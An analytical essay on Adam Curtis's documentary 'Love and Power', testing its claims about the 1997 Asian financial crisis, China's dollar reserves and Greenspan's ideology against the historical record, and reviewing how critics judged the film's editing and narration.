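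Thailand gave up the peg on 2 July 1997, after its central bank had committed most of its reserves to defending it. By January the dollar cost more than 50 baht. The panic spread to Indonesia and then to South Korea, a far larger and richer economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, arranged a loan package for each country that included money from other lenders. Some of the promised money never arrived.

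| | IMF commitment | Whole package | Fall in output, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | $4 billion | $17 billion | about 8% |
| Indonesia | $11 billion | $42 billion | about 13% |
| South Korea | $21 billion | $58 billion | about 5% |

An investor interviewed by PBS blamed commercial banks that should have known better and rating agencies that gave the Asian countries top ratings until the crisis. Governments share the blame because they had promised to maintain the peg, so Asia before 1997 was not a pure case of markets left to balance themselves.

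### Stiglitz, Rubin and the lenders

Curtis charges that Rubin ran the rescue for the benefit of Western finance. A blogger's detailed summary, *The Hitchcock of Late Capitalism* (2011), describes a sequence that shows Rubin defending his actions as serving the "global economy" between pictures of Indonesia falling apart. Suharto, Indonesia's ruler, accepts the IMF's terms, the rupiah promptly loses 80% of its value, and the loans go straight to repaying Western lenders.

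The main witness is the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1995 to early 1997. In the film he says that the council warned about the fragility of the Asian economies, and that Rubin's Treasury kept the warnings from the president. He describes the underlying disagreement in his book *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002). The council saw no American national interest in pressing South Korea to open its financial markets quickly, but the Treasury pushed for it, and Wall Street stood to gain. A Treasury memorandum from June 1996 supports his account of the pressure on Korea. Nicholas Kristof and David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 1999 that it listed what the Treasury wanted from Korea, which included easier foreign borrowing by Korean companies but not better bank regulation.

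That supports the claim about pressure on Korea. The claim about blocked warnings depends much more on Stiglitz's word, and he had left the White House for the World Bank before the baht fell, so he did not see from the inside how Clinton was briefed during the rescue. The dates also weaken the film's suggestion that the Lewinsky scandal distracted Clinton. By the time the story broke on 21 January 1998, all three countries had IMF programmes, and Clinton had telephoned Suharto about Indonesia's.

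Rubin's memoir, *In an Uncertain World* (2003), presents the crisis as a panic that could have spread through the world economy. He accepts that the loans helped some creditors who had lent carelessly, and calls this an unwelcome by-product of helping the countries. At a memorial meeting for Greenspan, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Alan Greenspan’s Legacy as Chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026), Rubin recalled weekly breakfasts with Greenspan and Larry Summers, Rubin's deputy, at which they discussed everything except interest rates. He said Greenspan always followed Rand's individualism but insisted that economies must work for everyone.

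The IMF's money did help foreign lenders get their money back, at least in Korea. The IMF lent dollars to the state, the Korean central bank passed dollars to commercial banks, and those banks repaid their foreign creditors, so private debts became public ones. But "Western lenders" is a loose description of who benefited. According to the Bank for International Settlements, foreign banks had about $230 billion in outstanding loans to the three countries in mid-1997, including about $85 billion from Japanese banks and about $19 billion from American banks. The United States put no money of its own into the Thai package. Many Indonesian companies stopped paying their debts, so their foreign creditors took heavy losses, as did foreigners who owned Asian shares. Rescuing local banks cost taxpayers more, and in Indonesia it cost more than half a year's output.

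In 1998 Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, wrote an article in Foreign Affairs defending its demands for high interest rates, budget restraint and the closure of failed banks. He argued that countries with large dollar debts had to stop their currencies falling, and that the IMF relaxed its budget targets once it saw how deep the recessions were. Stiglitz replied that high interest rates bankrupted companies and frightened investors away. The Thai firm illustrates their disagreement. If it also has a local loan of 20 million baht, raising the rate from 13% to 20% costs it 1.4 million baht a year. If that increase holds the dollar at 40 baht instead of 50, it saves the firm 10 million baht on its dollar debt, so the firm is better off. But if bankruptcies drive the currency down anyway, the firm has to pay both the extra interest and more baht for its dollar debt.

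Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs, in *The East Asian Financial Crisis* (1998), thought creditors' behaviour mattered more than the borrowers' faults or the IMF's cures. Suppose a country owes $20 billion within a year and holds $12 billion in reserves. If every lender renews, nobody loses. If they all ask for repayment, only the first 60% get their money. A sensible lender who expects the others to run will run first, even from a country that could have paid in time. In mid-1997, short-term foreign debts were roughly 1.5 times reserves in Thailand, 1.7 times in Indonesia and twice in Korea. Private capital flows to five Asian economies swung from an inflow of $93 billion in 1996 to an outflow of $12 billion in 1997. Radelet and Sachs criticised the IMF for adding to the fear, above all when Indonesia closed sixteen banks in November 1997 and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from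 others.

Korea's recovery fits their account well. The first IMF loan, in early December, did not stop the outflow. Rubin's Treasury and other governments stopped it by pressing the banks, beginning on Christmas Eve, to renew their loans. In January the banks agreed to exchange about $24 billion of short-term debt for longer loans guaranteed by the Korean government, so taxpayers carried the risk.

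The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a mixed verdict in a 2003 report that covered Indonesia and Korea but not Thailand. It found that the IMF had noticed weaknesses in both countries but underestimated them. The first Korean programme had too little usable money behind it, and an earlier effort to persuade foreign banks to keep their money in Korea might have helped. In Indonesia, the IMF had no full plan for the country's banks, and Suharto did not carry out the agreements he had signed.

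Curtis is right that ordinary people in Asia suffered for mistakes that foreign lenders had helped to make, but the link with his larger thesis is much weaker. Officials who assemble rescue packages worth about $118 billion do not believe that markets will stabilise themselves, and Rubin's whole defence is that this market would not have done so.

### China's bonds and the American boom

Curtis claims that China's leaders drew a lesson from the Asian crisis and, in words Film Comment quotes, "designed a system to manage America". The film spends less time on this last link in his argument than on Rand's and Clinton's sex lives, as Spiked's *Bill Clinton and Ayn Rand* (2011) complained.

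The mechanism is real. When a Chinese exporter earned dollars, China's central bank bought them with newly created yuan, which stopped the yuan from rising and kept Chinese goods cheap. It then invested the dollars, largely in American government bonds. More demand for bonds raises their price, which lowers interest rates. If a bond pays $50 a year forever and costs $1,000, its buyer earns 5%. If heavy buying pushes the price to $1,250, a new buyer earns 4%. Mortgage rates tend to fall too, and investors who want more than 4% look for riskier things to buy.

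The dates only partly support the idea that China planned this. It had held its currency at about 8.3 yuan to the dollar since the mid-1990s, before the crisis, and was praised in 1998 for refusing to devalue when its neighbours' currencies fell. The yuan became cheap later, as Chinese industry grew more productive while the exchange rate stayed fixed until 2005. The bond purchases do fit a lesson from 1997, that a country with large enough reserves never needs to go to the IMF. China's reserves grew from about $140 billion that year to more than $1.9 trillion in 2008. But the purchases don't show that its leaders meant to manage America, because a government that wanted only export jobs and insurance would have bought the same bonds.

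Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor and later Greenspan's successor, gave the best-known version of the economic argument in a 2005 speech on the "global saving glut". Developing countries went from borrowing $88 billion from the rest of the world in 1996 to lending it $205 billion in 2003. Asian governments were building up reserves, oil exporters had money to invest, and ageing rich countries were saving too. He argued that this saving explained why American long-term rates stayed low when the Fed raised short-term ones. His account treats China as one saver among several and doesn't involve any country managing another.

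The effect was useful to borrowers but modest. Francis and Veronica Warnock later estimated that without a year's purchases by foreign governments, the ten-year rate in 2005 would have been about 0.8 percentage points higher. Cutting the rate on a thirty-year mortgage of $200,000 from 6.8% to 6% lowers the monthly payment by 8%, from $1,304 to $1,199. By comparison, American house prices rose by more than 80% between 2000 and 2006.

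Claudio Borio and Piti Disyatat of the Bank for International Settlements argued in 2011 that Bernanke was wrong to focus on net flows between countries, which can leave out most of the lending. Suppose a German bank borrows $100 from an American money-market fund and buys $100 of American mortgage securities. The net flow between the two countries is zero, so the transaction adds nothing to any saving glut, yet an American home buyer has $100 of new credit. European banks did this on a huge scale before 2008, though Europe's net lending to America was small. Borio and Disyatat blamed the crisis on a banking system that could expand credit with too little restraint.

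Their reply explains the crash better because it accounts for the loans that failed. China mostly bought government bonds and the bonds of the state-backed mortgage agencies, which did not require American lenders to stop checking whether borrowers had an income. Private American and European banks financed those loans, and regulators, including Greenspan's Fed, allowed it.

### The flaw

On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Greenspan told a committee of the House of Representatives that he was in "shocked disbelief" that banks had not protected their own shareholders. He said he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. The chairman, Henry Waxman, asked whether his ideology had failed him. Greenspan agreed. He said he had gone by it, with considerable evidence that it worked exceptionally well, for forty years or more, which dates it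 to the last days of the Collective or earlier.

Greenspan gave up the belief that self-interest would make banks careful. That belief was close to the part of Rand's philosophy he had kept, and it did not depend on computers. But his prepared statement supports Curtis more directly than anything he said in 1996. In it he described a vast risk-management system that mathematicians and finance experts had built using advances in computing and communications, and said that "the whole intellectual edifice" had collapsed in the summer of 2007. The banks had fed their models data from only the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria. He thought they would have had to hold far more capital if the data had also covered periods of stress.

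## How the film persuades, and what its critics say

Greenspan's confession gave Curtis a strong ending, but he first had to hold viewers' attention through most of an hour of economics, philosophy and gossip. He did this largely with editing, music and his own narration. Most reviewers admired the result, but many did not quite trust it.

### "Suzanne" in slow motion

The method is clearest in the passage after Clinton agrees to leave the economy to the markets. Curtis plays "Monkey 23", by the rock duo The Kills, over the story of Greenspan's worries about productivity. Watching it, Rick Poynor of Design Observer felt that everything was running down. Curtis says that "a sense of lethargy and quietness" came over the White House, as if the president had nothing to do. He then shows Monica Lewinsky in a crowd, in slow motion, gazing at Clinton, whose face is out of view, while Leonard Cohen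 sings the lines in "Suzanne" about wanting to travel blind with a woman. For the scandal itself, Curtis chose "Blue Velvet", a joke about Lewinsky's blue dress that Montgomery particularly liked (*All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace, BBC2, Monday*, 2011).

The footage itself shows only a greeting in a crowd. Slow motion stretches it into a long look, and the song makes the look seem like devotion. The narration appears to explain the affair by implying that the president had little to do after giving his power to the markets. Curtis never says that one led to the other. He presents them in sequence and uses the words "as if", which lets him suggest a cause without claiming it.

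Curtis had already used the footage seven years earlier in *The Power of Nightmares*, in a story about the American right's campaign against Clinton. When Film Comment's interviewer asked about the difference, Curtis said that the later version wasn't ironic. "They were in love, I decided," he said, and added that all the other journalists had decided the opposite. He may be right, but he couldn't have learned it from the footage, since he had used the same footage to tell a different story.

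A viewer can easily conclude from the film that Clinton gave up his power, that idleness led to the affair, and that the affair left the Treasury free to run the rescue of Asia. The Arts Desk's reviewer took much of this from the film, describing Clinton as a "mere bystander" weakened by the affair.

The dates don't fit the film's suggestion that Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky distracted him from the Asian financial crisis. The affair began on 15 November 1995, during a government shutdown caused by a budget fight between Clinton and a Republican Congress. The White House was quiet that week only because the shutdown kept most of the staff at home, and unpaid interns such as Lewinsky answered the phones. Clinton ended the affair in May 1997, more than five weeks before Thailand gave up its currency peg, and the scandal broke only after the IMF rescues had begun. In between, he did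 have some reason to be preoccupied. He was fighting Paula Jones's sexual harassment lawsuit, and her lawyers put Lewinsky on their witness list that December. To show that any of this mattered, Curtis would have to name a decision about Asia that Clinton missed.

Curtis's voice holds the material together. Chris Darke wrote in his Film Comment profile that it could make the collapse of capitalism sound like a forecast of fine weather, while the pictures rush past. In *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival*, an article for historians who teach with the films, Scarth notes that some images illustrate the narration and others only create an impression. Viewers have little time to tell which is which. Scarth suggests that the clash between voice and pictures may be a way of drawing attention to the seductions of historical documentary.

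Few viewers seem to have taken it that way. In Den of Geek's *All Watched Over By Machines Of Loving Grace episode 1 review*, the writer found the Pong footage disquieting and wondered whether this was because of the experiment or the "clever, sly manner" in which Curtis had edited it. The editing is the more likely cause, because the people in the hall enjoyed themselves so much.

Curtis later left his voiceover out of *Shifty*, his 2025 series about Britain, because he thought its objectivity would distract from how the shift of power affected people's minds, according to Ewens (2025) in *Documentarian Adam Curtis*.

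### Who believed in the dream?

John Preston, in The Daily Telegraph, saw flashes of brilliance but also an "infuriating glibness", and complained that Curtis took very big bites and did hardly any chewing. Hoggart (2011), in *In your dreams*, compared the film to a half-remembered dream whose logic viewers have to infer because Curtis has already hurried on. A writer for The Boar, in *All Watched Over by Adam Curtis*, thought that Curtis presents questionable conclusions "in ways that precisely suppress their questionability", and resented being made to feel churlish for noticing.

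In *‘All Watched Over’ tells us information isn’t power, technology isn’t freedom*, The Conversation's reviewer also suspected a conjuring trick, but decided that Curtis makes implausible leaps to reach a plausible argument that power stays with the powerful. This is too generous, because plenty of people already think that, and the film is interesting because Curtis claims to know how it happened. If the leaps fail, he has only told viewers what they already thought. He said something similar about *The Power of Nightmares*, telling Film Comment that he had been "pushing at an open door in people's minds".

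In The Observer, Andrew Anthony objected to Curtis's claim that "we" dreamed of a stable world, saying he couldn't recall ever believing in one. He added that the real Randian hero of the film was Curtis, the determined individual who sees through everyone else's illusions. Jennings (2011), in *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace, by Adam Curtis, BBC2*, a review for the anarchist paper *Freedom*, made the same objection from much further left. Jennings thought it lazy to talk about what "we" believe without asking who believed it, how sincerely, and what they stood to gain.

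The word matters because Curtis makes two different claims with it. His evidence concerns Greenspan, some entrepreneurs and a few bankers. If they alone believed in self-stabilising markets, the film is about an elite's mistake. But his ending depends on the wider public having shared the belief, since he says that people now know it has failed and cannot imagine an alternative. His interviewees worked in technology, finance and government, and they can't tell him what everyone else thought.

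The most damaging criticism of Curtis's method is *The Loving Trap*, a three-minute parody that the artist Ben Woodhams put on YouTube in 2011. It uses old footage of people dancing, sans serif captions and a grave voice-over, in which Woodhams compares Curtis's films to "a drunken late-night Wikipedia binge with pretensions to narrative coherence". As The Stinging Fly's *Can’t Get You Out of My Head* recounts, Woodhams talks only about Curtis for two minutes, then announces that, as a result, Thabo Mbeki swept to power in the next general election. The line is funny because it sounds right, which shows that Curtis's tone can make any two events seem connected. The tone is therefore no evidence that the connections in "Love and Power" are real. A writer in The Spectator Australia called the parody so cruel and accurate that Curtis might never work again, but conceded that only famous people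 attract parodies.

Philosophy for Life's *This is the story of how Adam Curtis became part of the media culture* raises a related problem. Its author, who once sent Curtis a handmade job application, thinks he is defending human reason against illusion. But Curtis likes to cut from people dancing, with happy music, to machines, with horror music, which frightens viewers without giving them a reason to be afraid.

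Curtis's admirers answer that critics have reviewed the argument and ignored the film. The Stinging Fly calls him a didactic artist whose style can't be separated from his substance, and says he makes people feel a political paralysis that other writers only describe. In a review of the episode, Poynor said designers could learn from how Curtis builds an argument out of image, sound and text, and that criticism on television has to move people as well as inform them, or they won't fight back. These are good reasons to value the film, especially its closing minutes, where Curtis describes a feeling of helplessness that many viewers recognised. But the film's emotional effect isn't evidence of why Clinton left Asia to his Treasury secretary.

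### Rand as villain

David Bowden, in Spiked, called Rand "a ready-made stage villain". He thought that both her admirers and her enemies exaggerate her influence, and he was startled to hear an economist of Stiglitz's standing blame a dead novelist for the handling of the Asian crisis. Delingpole (2011), in *Is he a genius?*, suspected that Curtis included her because right-wing people like her. Hoggart complained that the film never explains why she inspired Silicon Valley. The evidence for her influence there is thin, which supports these critics, though Greenspan's debt to her is real.

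Critics suggested sources other than Rand for the belief in self-stabilising markets. Gary Day, in Times Higher Education, proposed the Mont Pelerin Society, which the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek founded in 1947 to promote free markets. Hayek fits Curtis's theme much better than Rand does, because he had a theory of order through feedback and she never offered one. In a 1945 essay he described the price system as a kind of telecommunications network. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. Curtis may have noticed that Hayek fits better, since by September 2011 he had written about him on his blog. Philosophy for Life traces the idea further back, through Adam Smith to the Stoics of ancient Greece. Belief in natural balance is therefore much older than computers, but an idea that old can't explain why banks changed so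 much in the 1990s.

Alasdair Thompson (2011), in *Review - All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, dealt more directly with the banks. Thompson, then a doctoral student, pointed to the efficient market hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that an asset's price already reflects everything there is to know about it. If so, traders can't use yesterday's rise to predict tomorrow's price change, and mathematicians can treat price changes as random and calculate the odds of a loss. But Thompson noted that a share that has risen for a week is slightly more likely to rise the next day, while over longer periods prices tend to fall back. He also warned that blaming computers excuses the people who wrote the models, misread the results or failed to regulate them, and encourages the hope that a better model will fix everything.

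Bowden doubted that ideas were the cause. He argued that finance came to dominate because it was the safest way for governments "lacking authority or purpose" to keep the system going. He offered no evidence in his short review, but the sociologist Greta Krippner made a similar case at length in *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011). She argued that American officials freed credit markets from the 1970s onwards to escape hard choices about who should get what. Curtis, by contrast, thinks faith in markets came first and weakened politics. He told Film Comment that politicians who give power to the market have no other story left to offer voters. Clinton's early dealings with Wall Street fit Bowden's account slightly better, because Clinton was courting bankers before Greenspan had advised him.

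Bowden also said that Rand would hardly have approved of Greenspan, given the "enormous levels of state intervention" on his watch. One test of this claim is the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in September 1998. At the start of that year the fund held about $130 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of its own capital, so it would have been wiped out if those assets had lost just under 4% of their value. A strict Objectivist would have let it fail and let its lenders learn from their losses. McDonough (1998), president of the New York Fed, told Congress that a disorderly collapse would have posed "unacceptable risks to the American economy". The heads of the big Wall Street firms met in his boardroom to seek a solution, which the Richmond Fed calls an unprecedented gathering.

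"Enormous" overstates the intervention. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, point out that the fourteen firms put up all the money and the Fed lent none of its own. Those firms had lent to the fund or invested alongside it, so they had their own reasons to pay. But the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* says the New York Fed coordinated the rescue, so officials did not leave the market to stabilise itself. The Fed also cut interest rates three times between late September and mid-November.

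Greenspan defended the rescue before the same committee as McDonough and doubted that regulating hedge funds directly would work. He opposed many rules before a crisis but was willing to step in once it came. Bowden is right that this isn't Rand's capitalism, and it isn't quite the film's version either, although Curtis seemed to accept the point a few months later when he told Film Comment that the supposed free market is "really a technocratic, managed system".

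Bowden's complaint about China can be checked by timing the film. The library of the Wentworth Institute of Technology lists the segments of Films Media Group's *Love and Power* (2012), an educational edition that runs just under 52 minutes.

| Segment | Length |
|---|---|
| "Ayn Rand in Love" | 3:26 |
| "The Power of Love" | 1:46 |
| "Collision of Love and Power" | 2:23 |
| "China Takes Control" | 2:02 |

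The China segment, which connects the Asian crisis to the crash of 2008, takes up about 4% of this edition. The love segments add up to 7 minutes 35 seconds, almost four times as long. The titles are only a rough guide to the contents, and the "Collision" segment may well include some of the Asian crisis, but "Ayn Rand in Love" alone is longer than the China segment. The hour-long broadcast had several more minutes, but most of them would have to be about China to change the comparison.

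### Protest without leaders

The Boar's writer also objected to the politics, mainly of the second episode, where Curtis concludes from the failure of the hippie communes that leaderless networks can bring people together but give them no idea what to do next. The Boar replied that people have organised themselves from below since before the French Revolution, and were doing so again in 2011 in the Arab uprisings and in Britain's protests against spending cuts. Curtis had publicly attacked UK Uncut, one of the British groups, which occupied shops and banks over tax avoidance. The writer concluded that Curtis could imagine no rescue except a paternal state.

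Curtis told Film Comment that he had no fixed politics but leaned towards libertarianism. He said he had got into "terrible trouble" for criticising the student movement's obsession with non-hierarchical systems, but he did not retract the criticism. He said the left would get nowhere that way because people need a story about where they are going.

Events have supported both sides. The Conversation's reviewer, who shared Curtis's doubts, warned that the revolutions of 2011 could lead to a new despotism because the protesters had no established organisation. In Egypt, the army took power two years later. UK Uncut had a narrower aim and did better. In December 2012, when the group was about to occupy its cafés, Starbucks offered to pay about £20 million in British tax over two years, though a parliamentary committee and the newspapers had also pressed the company. Leaderless groups seem to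 work well when everyone already agrees on the target, as the crowd playing Pong did.

A related criticism is that Curtis gives ordinary people no active role. The White Review's *On Adam Curtis* cites a 2015 article by Dan Hancox, who wrote that they appear in the films "without agency or distinction". In "Love and Power", novelists, bankers, entrepreneurs and presidents drive events, while Asian taxpayers appear mostly as victims. Jennings thought this encouraged the passivity that Curtis deplores.

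### What Curtis says in reply

Curtis told *Film Comment* that he wanted to make something "both causal and analytical" that was also about emotion and character. He called the three films experiments and accepted that some people found the mixture baffling. He described himself as "fundamentally a historian" who borrows tricks from art and pop music. He said that *The Power of Nightmares*, without the artifice, was a solid and rather plodding historical essay. He tells a story, argues for an interpretation at the beginning and end, and leaves viewers free to disagree.

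This defence works for some of "Love and Power". The account of how foreign lenders got their money out of Korea doesn't depend on the music or the archive footage, and much of it is true. The defence doesn't work for the Lewinsky sequence, which makes its argument mostly through artifice. Viewers also find it harder to disagree with an interpretation when the film presents it through a love song in the middle of the story.

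Curtis has changed his mind about computers. In a 2021 interview with Niemi, in *Can’t Get You Out of My Head*, he said that fear of manipulation by social media had become "overblown hysteria", and acknowledged that this differed from what he had said before. He explained that he was a journalist who responded to what he found, and that he had no consistency. The change doesn't affect his account of Greenspan, but it weakens the ending of "Love and Power", in which people are helpless parts of a system that computers helped to build.

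Curtis went further in 2025, telling Ewens that much of what people blame on the internet was happening before it existed. Ewens describes *Shifty* as a story in which finance takes over from politics, with the technology industry as its accomplice. In 2011 Curtis had introduced "Love and Power" as a story about the rise of the machines.
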